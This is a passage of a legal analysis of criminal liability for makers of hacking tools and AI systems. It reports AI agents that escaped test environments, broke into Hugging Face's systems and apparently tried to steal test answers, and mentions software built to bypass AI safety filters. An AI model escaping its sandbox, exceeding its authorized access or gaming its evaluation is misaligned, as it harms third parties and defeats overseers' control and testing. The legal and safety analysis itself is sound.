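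| 17 U.S.C. §§ 1201 and 1204 | Supplying tools that are primarily designed to get around locks on copyrighted works, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose | Willfulness, and a motive of commercial advantage or private financial gain | 5 years |

The password offence may also cover selling a working method of attack, because the Senate committee behind the 1986 act wanted "password" to include detailed instructions for getting into someone else's computer. A researcher who publishes the same method as a warning lacks the intent to defraud that the offence requires.

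The other two laws depend mainly on what the tool is for. Someone who sells a microphone hidden in a pen can be guilty under section 2512 even if no buyer ever uses it. The word "primarily" protects makers of general products such as ordinary telephones, which can record a conversation secretly but are mainly used for other things. The remote-control program in the example would be safe for the same reason, but a version that did little except secretly copy other people's messages would not be.

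### Why carelessness does not make an accomplice

A maker that never thought about criminals cannot have wanted their crimes to succeed. Even a reckless maker, which knows that criminals will probably misuse its product and releases it anyway, has usually only accepted their crimes as a consequence of doing business. An intruder can be guilty under (a)(5)(C) of damage he could not have foreseen, but he has already chosen to break in, whereas the toolmaker has sold a lawful product. *Taamneh* also gives a practical reason for limiting the toolmaker's liability, which is that ordinary merchants would otherwise be liable for any misuse of their goods, and mail carriers could be liable for what letters contain.

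Some scholars think this leaves too much harm for which nobody is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes that AI developers should face strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind, for public harm and systemic risks, as well as offences based on failures of corporate governance. Courts could not create such crimes by stretching section 2, because only Congress can create federal crimes. Section 2512 already punishes a maker who merely had reason to know what a device was for, but it covers a small class of products with few honest uses. If Congress applied a similar standard to general software, a maker could face prison for misjudging what strangers would do with it.

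A victim may still be able to sue a careless toolmaker for damages under a state's negligence law, because paragraph (g) of the CFAA bars claims for negligent software design only under that Act.

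## Which makers of software have been prosecuted for what others did with it?

Between 2015 and 2022, federal judges sentenced the men behind six programs or services that customers used to attack other people's computers. Ruslans Bondars and Matthew Gatrel went to trial. The other four pleaded guilty without a jury weighing the evidence, so their cases show more about which toolmakers prosecutors pursue than about how far the law extends.

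| Tool and maker | Legal theory | Main evidence of intent, proved or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackshades, Alex Yücel | Intentional damage under (a)(5)(A), by using the program and selling it to others | Features for finding card numbers and spreading infections; advertising on hacker forums; stolen passwords on his server | Guilty plea; 57 months |
| NanoCore and Net Seal, Taylor Huddleston | Aiding and abetting intrusions | Sales on a hacker forum; payments from the author of a spying program; his own admission | Guilty plea; 33 months |
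| LuminosityLink, Colton Grubbs | Conspiracy to access computers unlawfully, with money laundering and hiding property from seizure | Advice to customers on breaking in | Guilty plea; 30 months |
| Kronos and UPAS Kit, Marcus Hutchins | Conspiracy, and the wiretap-device offence in section 2512 | A demonstration video; sales through a partner; supply to a known cybercriminal | Guilty plea; time served |
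| Scan4You, Ruslans Bondars | Conspiracy, and aiding and abetting intrusions | Advertising to hackers; aliases; messages about avoiding arrest | Jury verdict; 14 years |
| DownThem, Matthew Gatrel | Conspiracy, and impairing computers | Advice on disabling targets; attacks he launched to win customers | Jury verdict; 2 years |

### Remote control in secret

A remote access tool, or RAT, lets one person operate another's computer from a distance. Support staff use such tools to repair colleagues' machines. Blackshades, a RAT that Alex Yücel created with Michael Hogue and typically sold for $40, let buyers control a computer without its owner's knowledge. They could read the victim's files, record every keystroke and switch on the webcam. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware That Enabled Users Around The World*, several thousand people in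 more than 100 countries bought it and infected more than half a million computers.

Yücel, like Lori Drew, argued that the CFAA was too vague to apply to him. He pointed out that remote access tools (RATs) are legal and that courts disagreed about whether merely copying files counts as "damage". In *United States v. Yucel*, the trial judge, Castel (2015), answered that a new computer responds only to its owner's commands, and that a hidden RAT changes this by letting a stranger control it. Installing the program without permission is therefore damage, whatever the stranger does next. An office support tool causes no damage, because the owner has agreed to it.

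The same reasoning gives some support to the argument that Morris intended damage merely by hiding his worm on other people's machines, although the worm gave nobody the lasting control that Castel stressed. The ruling also makes a toolmaker's intent easier to prove. If secretly installing a RAT is itself damage, a seller who wants his customers to do so wants them to cause damage, even if he doesn't care what they steal afterwards.

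The indictment accused Yücel of infecting computers himself as well as selling the program to people who did. Prosecutors alleged that his server held thousands of stolen usernames and passwords, and that he had emailed a business partner about credit card numbers he had stolen. If he did infect computers himself, he could hardly argue that he expected his customers to use the program lawfully. He received 57 months in prison. One customer, who had stolen account information from more than 400 people, received two years.

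Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, had a better claim to be an ordinary seller. He sold his RAT, NanoCore, on Hack Forums, a site popular with inexperienced hackers. He also wrote Net Seal, which let software developers take payments and prevent copying. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2017) examined his defence after an article in The Daily Beast presented him as a naive developer whose customers misused his work. Huddleston had used Net Seal to cut off buyers who boasted of breaking the law. He complained that criminals also used TeamViewer, a commercial remote-access product, but the FBI had not raided its headquarters.

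Allison Nixon, a researcher who had spent years studying the forum, replied that selling a RAT there while scolding people for spying with it was at best the conduct of "the most naive software developer on the Earth". Net Seal both helped and hurt Huddleston's defence. Zachary Shames used it to sell a keylogger, a program that records what people type, to more than 3,000 buyers. According to the indictment, the buyers used the keylogger to get into more than 16,000 computers, and Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston.

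Mark Rumold, a lawyer at EFF, thought the government might struggle. He didn't read the charges as making the sale of a RAT illegal, and he expected the case to depend on who had known what, and when. Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, admitting that he had meant his products to be used maliciously, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017). The Net Seal part of the plea extends liability furthest, because Net Seal never touched a victim's computer. Huddleston was only helping a man who was helping others to break in, but he was still liable once he had admitted wanting the break-ins to happen.

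Colton Grubbs, of Kentucky, called his RAT, LuminosityLink, a legitimate administration tool, according to the security company Sophos. More than 6,000 people paid $39.99 each for it, about $240,000 in total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* stresses that he knew "some customers" would use it on unsuspecting victims. The honest seller of any popular remote-control program knows that too, but Grubbs also advised customers, in posts and group chats, on how to use LuminosityLink for break-ins.

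### Is it a crime to write and sell malware?

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, ransomware that was locking computers around the world. Three months later the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas on charges of writing Kronos, malware that stole online banking credentials, demonstrating it in a video and leaving a partner to sell it. Techdirt's *The Indictment Against Malware Researcher Marcus Hutchines Is Really Weird* (2017) discusses Orin Kerr's question of whether creating and selling malware is a crime at all.

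Hutchins's lawyers built on Kerr's doubts. In a brief quoted in emptywheel's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr's Arguments* (2018), they pointed out that the CFAA does not use the word "malware" and is concerned with "what an actor uses it to do". Hutchins had sold a program, and they argued that the indictment contained no facts showing he intended to damage anyone's computer.

In *United States v. Hutchins*, trial judge Stadtmueller refused to dismiss the case in 2019. He left Hutchins's intent for a jury to decide and, on the wiretap charges, held that software can be a "device" for intercepting communications. He also pointed out that section 2512 bans advertising any device for secret interception, even one that wasn't designed for it. A company that sells an ordinary monitoring program can therefore commit a felony by promoting it as a way to spy on a spouse.

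KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that Hutchins pleaded guilty in April 2019 to conspiracy and the section 2512 offence, and that prosecutors dropped the other eight charges. No jury therefore considered his intent. He was sentenced to time served and a year of supervision. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), the judge thought that stopping WannaCry mattered far more than the malware Hutchins had written. The light sentence is therefore weak evidence of how seriously courts take the sale of malware, and Kerr's question remains open for defendants who only sold it.

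### A service that never broke into anything

Scan4You checked whether antivirus programs would recognize a file as malicious. Legitimate scanning services share what users upload with antivirus companies, which can then block it. Ruslans Bondars, who ran Scan4You from Latvia, promised not to share anything. A hacker could adjust a program and scan it again until nothing detected it. One customer tested malware that criminals later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer. The developer of Citadel, a program that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You's checks into it.

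Bondars said he had built a legitimate service, never dealt with customers directly and knew nothing of their plans. His claim had some plausibility, since a company's own testers may also want to keep their attack programs away from antivirus makers. The jury convicted him of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusions, but not of aiding wire fraud.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions. Judge Diaz (2020), in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, compared Bondars to a man convicted in the 1980s of supplying blank plastic cards to credit card forgers. The buyers would have had no lawful use for the cards, so a jury could infer that the seller intended them to be used unlawfully. The comparison is imperfect, because an honest tester might have wanted to use Scan4You. But Bondars and his partner had advertised on hacker forums, used aliases, and run their own malware through the service.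 When British police arrested a business associate, the pair discussed scaling back but then carried on as before.

Bondars also wanted the jurors told that a sale is not in itself a conspiracy. The appeals court thought the instructions already covered this by requiring that he deliberately joined a criminal agreement. For the conspiracy to aid intrusions, the verdict form required that he knew of a particular intrusion, under way or about to happen, and intended to further it. He did not have to know who the customer was. The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later panels, and it came before the Supreme Court ruled for Twitter and the gun manufacturers. Bondars would cite those rulings today, but a jury would probably still convict him because of his own hacking and his talk of avoiding arrest.

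Scan4You's operator was sentenced to 14 years, about five times the 33 months that the same judge had given Huddleston. The judge put the losses at $20.5 billion. Announcing the sentence, an official said that the government made "no distinction between service providers like Scan4You and the hackers they assist" (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*). The two can be punished alike, but prosecutors have to prove different things against each.

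### A service that attacked on request

Matthew Gatrel's website, DownThem, sold subscriptions for attacks that flood a target with traffic until it loses its internet connection. Gatrel's servers sent small requests to other people's badly configured devices and forged the victim's address as the sender, so the replies went to the victim. A request of under 100 bytes can produce a reply 60 to 70 times as large (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021). About 2,000 registered users launched more than 200,000 attacks.

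Customers chose the victims, but Gatrel's own servers carried out the attacks, so he was more like someone paid to do damage than the seller of a RAT. The jury convicted him of impairing computers as well as of conspiracy. It had plenty of evidence of his intent. He advised customers on the best way to disable particular kinds of target. He also attacked prospective customers' intended victims and sent the customers a screenshot as proof, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Convicted of Federal Criminal Charges*. He faced up to 35 years in prison and received two.

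### What set these men apart from ordinary sellers

The most common evidence in these cases is a sales pitch aimed at criminals. Advertising on a hacker forum is not a crime, and security professionals read such forums too, but choosing to advertise there suggests which buyers the seller expected. Calling the product an administration tool, as Grubbs did, is a weak defense when the seller's other messages contradict that description.

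Customer support is stronger evidence, because it can connect the seller to a particular crime. A seller who explains how to infect a stranger's computer knows what the buyer wants to do and has helped with it. Gatrel's demonstrations went further, because each one was itself an attack.

A capability looks criminal mainly when the buyer has little other use for it. Blackshades searched victims' disks for 16-digit numbers, which were likely to be credit card numbers, and it could send infected links to a victim's friends in the victim's name. It is hard to think of an honest use for the second feature. Employers and parents, however, sometimes record keystrokes lawfully. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks that professional testers use, can do much of what the convicted men's products did, but its publisher, Rapid7, sells it openly to security teams and has never faced charges over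 its users' crimes.

Huddleston's habit of cutting off lawbreakers was evidence in his favor, and a jury might have believed him if he had sold elsewhere. Convictions are a skewed sample because prosecutors prefer defendants whose chat logs reveal their intentions, so the absence of a case against a more discreet seller doesn't prove that he acted lawfully.

### Publishing the code: Mirai

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built Mirai in 2016 and launched attacks with it. Like the Morris worm, Mirai guessed passwords and spread by itself, but it infected cameras and home routers, which its controllers used to flood websites with traffic. At the end of September, Jha gave the program away by posting its source code on Hack Forums, where others could read and change it. Three weeks later, other people used a variant to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, making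 Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

The three men pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to violate the CFAA with the network of infected devices they had built and run themselves. The Justice Department said that their involvement with the original Mirai had ended when Jha published the code, and that other criminals had since used variants of it. The department did not charge them with those later attacks. In 2018 a judge in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service and ordered them to pay $127,000, after they had helped the FBI with other investigations. One of the people behind the attack that hit Dyn, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty separately in 2020.

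Jha's posting of the Mirai code is close to a case the Second Circuit never had to consider, in which Morris posts his worm's code and a stranger releases it. No court ruled on the question for Mirai either, because the defendants pleaded guilty to something else. But the ordinary rules for accomplices explain why prosecutors might have held back. According to his plea, Jha wanted an excuse if the police found the code on his computers, since anybody might have downloaded it by then. He knew of no particular attack his readers were planning, and he may not have cared whether they succeeded. If he had then helped one of them choose a target, he would have been in much the same position as Grubbs.

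### Is code protected speech?

Publishers can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects even advocating crime unless the speaker means to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Supreme Court set that test in 1969. It suits a speech to an angry crowd better than it suits instructions or a program, which someone may use years later.

In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of two men who had supplied, for use in illegal bookmaking, a program that recorded and analyzed sports bets. The judges accepted that a program might deserve protection in other circumstances, but found this one "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity". The Fourth Circuit reasoned similarly about a book in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered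 a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, and their relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. For that stage of the case, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect a publisher who deliberately helped with murder, and Paladin settled before a trial.

Courts have treated publishers without such intentions more favorably. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post an encryption program's source code online, which export rules treated as sending a weapon abroad without a license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion over what to license. It added, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government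 then relaxed the rules, so the decision never became binding.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a hacker magazine that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. Judge Jon Newman, who had written the *Morris* opinion ten years earlier, wrote for the Second Circuit that code is speech, but that the government may regulate what code does when somebody runs it if the law serves a substantial interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that banned the magazine from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, although nobody had shown that the magazine wanted people to pirate films.

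The First Amendment adds little protection for a toolmaker charged as an accomplice, because proof that he published the code to help a crime succeed defeats the free speech defence as well as the claim of innocence. The First Amendment matters much more when a law bans the publication itself and doesn't require that proof.

California has passed such a law for printable guns. Early in 2026 the state and the city of San Francisco sued two companies and three men who run websites offering code for 3D-printed weapons. The California Attorney General's complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, alleges that they distributed more than 150 designs for guns and banned accessories. Investigators downloaded one of the designs in San Francisco and printed and assembled a working handgun in about eight and a half hours. The suit seeks penalties and a court order, not prison, and its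 claims are still allegations.

Since 2023 California has prohibited distributing code for making guns to anyone without a license to make them. Since 1 January 2026 it has also been unlawful to "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly aid, abet, promote, or facilitate" the unlawful manufacture of firearms. Recklessness is a much lower standard than the intent section 2 requires, and a publisher who knows that some readers will break the law would often meet it. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, the state can defend the ban on distributing files because the ban targets what a printer does with them. The word "promote" is harder to defend because it may also cover someone who merely praises a design.

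### Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

Prosecutors have charged cryptocurrency developers with an offence for which knowledge can be enough to convict. Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, which hid the source of cryptocurrency by letting users pay it into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address. Its users included North Korean hackers. From 2020 nobody, including the developers, could change or switch off the core programs. An appeals court held in 2024 that the Treasury could not use its sanctions powers to block those programs, because nobody owned them.

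Storm's prosecutors concentrated on the parts people did control, such as the website, and on his profit. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The charge he was convicted on covers people who move money for others knowing that it comes from crime, whether or not they want the crime to succeed. Storm asked the judge to throw out the verdict, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges.

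Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He also said the Department would not approve new charges of transmitting criminal money against developers whose software only automates transactions between users and who never hold the money. The Department can withdraw this promise, as it can its policy on the CFAA.

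It did not help the founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who had already pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. They had run the servers that mixed users' money, and prosecutors had evidence of "ill-intent" in their marketing. Hill had recommended Samourai on a forum for criminals to somebody looking for a way to clean dirty bitcoin.

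### AI accounts and a shooting

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over stolen access keys to its AI image service. It divides the group into creators, who built software for using the stolen keys and bypassing the service's safety filters; providers, who adapted and supplied that software; and users, who made the images. In February 2025 it named four of the alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer others to the police. If its allegations are right, the creators resemble Huddleston and Shames, and Microsoft, which ran the general-purpose service they misused, was the victim.

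In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that had killed two people a year earlier. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT, and Uthmeier alleged that it had answered questions about guns, ammunition and when the campus was busy. Uthmeier argued that a person who had given those answers would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual, publicly available answers and had not encouraged the crime.

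Florida, like the federal government, punishes those who aid or counsel a crime as principals. Uthmeier's comparison of the chatbot to a human adviser leaves out the difficulty of proving intent. A human adviser who knew the plan might well have wanted it to succeed, but the state cannot charge a chatbot, which is not a person. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the crime, and an employee who had never seen the conversation could not have intended it. If they proved that the company was careless, that might support a different charge or a civil claim.

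### General-purpose models and open weights

A company that sells a general-purpose model differs from the six convicted toolmakers on nearly every point that mattered in their cases. It advertises to everyone, most of its customers have lawful purposes, and it usually trains the model to refuse criminal requests and closes the accounts of people who make them. WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller promoted on criminal forums in 2023 as a model without the usual limits, looks much more like Blackshades, even if someone could also use it for honest work.

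The comparison becomes awkward with customer support. A chatbot may give a burglar the same advice that Grubbs gave his customers, and may do so thousands of times a day. Grubbs was guilty because he understood whom he was helping and helped anyway. A developer has no comparable intention if its model gives such advice against the developer's instructions. The developer's legal position is worse if its staff learn that a customer is planning a break-in and continue to serve that customer.

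An AI agent that runs on its developer's servers may also send the attack itself, as Gatrel's machines did. The developer can then no longer argue that it only supplied a tool, but it would still lack Gatrel's purpose unless it had built or sold the agent for attacks.

Open-weight AI models raise the questions that Mirai left unanswered. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model or retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer cannot cut off a criminal user, as Huddleston sometimes did, but that lack of control does not show that the developer wanted others to misuse the model. Nobody charged Jha over the later attacks, though he had published working attack software on a hacker forum, so a developer who releases a general-purpose model faces much less risk of liability for aiding and abetting. Safety tests showing that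 the model can help with break-ins would prove that the developer knew of a risk, but not that it knew of anyone's crime.

The free speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code. The panel in Bernstein's case protected code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers study weights and build on them, so a court might find some expression in publishing them, but under *Corley* the government could still regulate what a model does when someone runs it. The greater legal risk to publishers of weights therefore comes from a new statute like California's, which could punish reckless publication without proof that the developer wanted anyone to commit a crime.

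## Is a developer criminally liable if its AI breaks in unasked?

The toolmakers in those cases had customers who chose to misuse their software. In July 2026, AI models broke into other organizations' computers, although no customer had asked them to and, apparently, neither had the companies that built and ran the models. If anyone committed a crime, it was a developer or its staff, and prosecutors would have to prove it under a statute that Congress wrote for human intruders.

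### The July 2026 intrusions

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. It reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

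Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the models took between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints Hugging Face's summary. Some of this activity was on other parties' systems, which probably explains why California says the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to be connected with the exercises.

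Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. It said it had learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three organizations. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access.

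### Did the experiment escape the lab?

On 3 August Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the Hugging Face incident differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, had also compared the two, calling the incident the "most consequential hack" since the worm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*.

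Morris and OpenAI each started a program that then acted without further instructions, and each relied on a limit that failed. In both cases, third parties paid for the repairs.

But Morris released his worm on purpose into a network of other people's machines and hid where it came from. He lost control of how many copies it made. OpenAI wanted its models to stay inside the test, so the break-in itself was outside its control. The Second Circuit did not require prosecutors to prove that Morris intended the damage, but they still had to prove that he intended to enter computers without permission, and he plainly did.

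Schneier also thought the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. He is probably right about the politics, but the elements of the crime would be the same. The difference is that American officials would have had less reason to believe the company's explanation. Lori Drew's prosecution shows what can happen when public anger at a defendant precedes the search for a statute.

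### Who accessed Hugging Face's computers?

The models cannot be criminally liable, because the Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's suit against Perplexity that an AI agent is a tool, not a person. That case left a choice between the customer and the developer, but here there was no customer. OpenAI's staff started the models on OpenAI's own systems, so if any person accessed Hugging Face, it was someone at OpenAI or the company itself. The models passed through other parties' machines on the way, but that does not help OpenAI, since Morris's worm did the same.

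OpenAI's best defence is probably that it lacked intent. The statute punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer, and Congress chose that adverb to spare people who get into the wrong computer by mistake. OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that nobody there accessed anything, because a person uses a tool to enter a place only by directing it there. If a dog slips its lead and runs into a neighbor's house, nobody would say that the owner had entered the house. But the word "intentionally" implies that someone can access a computer by accident, which is probably what OpenAI did.

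### Did anyone mean to break in?

The Senate committee behind the 1986 wording explained that an intentional act or result must be the person's "conscious objective". Nothing that either company has disclosed suggests that its staff had the objective of entering strangers' computers. OpenAI had a reason to want its model to stay out, because a model that steals the answers spoils the test. Morris did not want the crashes either, but he misjudged the damage his program would do, while the companies misjudged what their models would access.

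A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's order was broad enough to cover Hugging Face. OpenAI did tell its models to break into computers, and someone who tells an agent to break in anywhere useful intends whatever break-ins follow. But the exercises set particular targets, and the order to attack them did not extend to the company that may store the answers.

Courts look for a company's guilty mind in the minds of its people, which do not include its AI models, so the models' own records are weaker evidence against OpenAI than they first appear. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff cites an independent report by the evaluation group METR. The report found that some agents' written reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". This would be strong evidence against OpenAI if the agents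 had been employees. The words "out of scope" even help OpenAI, because they suggest that its instructions did not cover the break-in.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A.* (2021) is the case that best supports the prosecution. It was a civil suit over a software update that Porsche sent remotely to a car. A federal court in Georgia held that the complaint adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires, even though Porsche had not wanted the damage the update caused. Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen* beside *Morris* as guidance for cases about AI. It suggests that a company can intend access through an automated process in which no employee touches the victim's machine, and that an innocent business purpose is not a defense. A prosecutor could argue that if the law covers a botched update, it should also cover a botched hacking test.

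Porsche chose to send the update to the cars but did not expect the effect. Like *Morris*, *Bowen* therefore supports liability without intent to harm, but it leaves open what happens when nobody chose which computer to access. The judge was also ruling only on whether a civil complaint could go forward, so he took the owner's allegations as true, and the decision binds no other court.

| | Morris | Porsche | OpenAI | Anthropic |
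|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant choose to enter the victims' computers? | Yes | Yes, as alleged | Not on the known facts | Not on the known facts |
| Did it want the damage? | Probably not | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| What went wrong | Too many copies | A faulty update | Models left the test | Test was connected to the internet by mistake |
| Legal result | Felony conviction | Civil claim of intent adequately alleged | Civil suits; no known criminal charge | No known criminal charge |

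Anthropic's position looks stronger than OpenAI's on this point. A tester who believes that everything his program can reach is part of the test does not intend to enter a stranger's computer, much like someone who reaches one by mistyping an address.

### Is recklessness enough?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could face liability under paragraph (a)(5)(B), which punishes reckless damage, if it deliberately switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. Many people would call that reckless, but the recklessness in that paragraph concerns only the damage, and the break-in must still be intentional.

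Suppose a tester thinks there is a one in ten chance that his agent will get out and break into somebody's server. He runs the test anyway, and the agent breaks into a server and wrecks it. He was reckless about both the entry and the damage, but he has not committed the offence because he did not intend the entry. Now suppose another man deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's server, just to look around, and takes every precaution against harming it. If the agent crashes the server anyway, he is guilty of at least the misdemeanor in (a)(5)(C), because he intended the entry.

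This odd-looking result follows from the choice Congress made in 1996, when it had little reason to consider software that selects its own targets.

If prosecutors could prove intentional access, the other elements would be fairly easy to prove. Nobody claims that Hugging Face had given permission. Under the reasoning in the Blackshades case, running a stranger's commands on a computer without the owner's consent is enough to impair its integrity. The $5,000 loss threshold would also be easy to meet. If an investigator on $100 an hour spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions, the work would take 293 hours and cost over $29,000.

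The Act's other main offences do not avoid the problem, because each requires intentional access or an intent to defraud or do damage.

### Whose intent would count?

A company can be a principal under the CFAA, but prosecutors would need to show that at least one employee intended the models to enter Hugging Face, or found out they were there and chose to let them continue. Combining what several employees knew would probably not be enough, because the offence requires intent. If OpenAI first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, there may have been no such employee.

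The evidence from before the attack therefore matters a great deal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A criminal court would have to know whether the signs were ignored or missed. An engineer who missed an alert was at most careless, but one who read it, understood that agents were inside a stranger's system and left them running is much closer to an intruder, because he allowed every later entry.

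The developer might argue that he only failed to act. Criminal law usually does not punish a failure to act, but it makes an exception for people who create a danger. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a couple who accidentally started a fire in an empty warehouse, and left without reporting it, could face manslaughter charges over the deaths of six firefighters. That was a state manslaughter case, and no court has applied it to section 1030. Still, a company that finds its agent in somebody else's network would be unwise to finish its test before shutting the agent down.

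### Prosecution, crash tests or a lawsuit

People who want a prosecution can make a better argument than the comparison with Morris. In the suit that Bot Mutiny describes, the plaintiff alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of part of OpenAI's test system on 26 June. OpenAI allegedly took that part offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before Hugging Face's record of the attack begins. If that is right, OpenAI restarted a hacking test just after its models had defeated the limits on it. Ordinary people go to prison for taking smaller risks with strangers' property. A fine or settlement may be a minor expense for a company of that size, but the prospect of a criminal trial might make an engineer refuse to run the test. However, this is an argument for a crime of recklessness, which section 1030 does not contain.

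Defenders of the tests compare them to crash tests. They argue that a developer can measure how dangerous a model is only by letting it try dangerous things with its refusals turned down. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that people should expect and even welcome accidents of this kind as technology grows more complicated. It considers the 1988 worm lucky because a domestic accident gave the country time to prepare for malicious attacks. Prosecutions could also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the victims might otherwise never have known.

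The point about disclosure is strong. The comparison with crash tests is weaker, because carmakers crash their cars on closed tracks. A carmaker whose test car got onto a public road would not be excused because the test was useful. The comparison is a reason to let a developer run the test, but not a reason for Hugging Face to bear the harm when the test gets out.

Ahmed Ghappour, a law professor, looks to negligence and product liability instead. A negligence claim avoids the problem of proving intent because it depends only on whether the company took reasonable care. Any damages go to the victim, whose lawyers can demand the company's internal documents.

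Product liability fits less well because it developed for goods that a maker puts on the market, and OpenAI was testing models it had not released. A negligence claim could also fail, because courts in many states refuse to compensate financial losses that do not come with physical injury or property damage. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that a compromised server counts as damaged property. It also may not want to sue a leading company in its own industry.

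### What the authorities did

State officials acted first. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early August and directed the company to keep everything relating to the intrusion. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the aim as transparency and accountability. Such a letter contains no criminal accusation, but it makes any later destruction of evidence much harder to explain. Alabama issued a subpoena, and Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry.

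On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, relying on a computer-crime statute, section 502 of California's Penal Code. That section covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. This wording suits LASST better than the CFAA's would, because knowledge is easier to prove than intent, and a company that starts an agent has more clearly caused access than carried it out.

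LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST's position is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The law removes one defense, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

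Section 502 lets the computer's owner sue, but Hugging Face has not done so. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs rely on a breach of another law if they have lost money or property themselves. The group alleges that it diverted dozens of staff hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the theory has some chance.

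LASST is seeking only court orders, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI to access computers knowingly and without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI says it never did so knowingly and called the suit "completely without merit". If the court granted the order, OpenAI would find a second incident harder to explain, and a company that willfully disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court.

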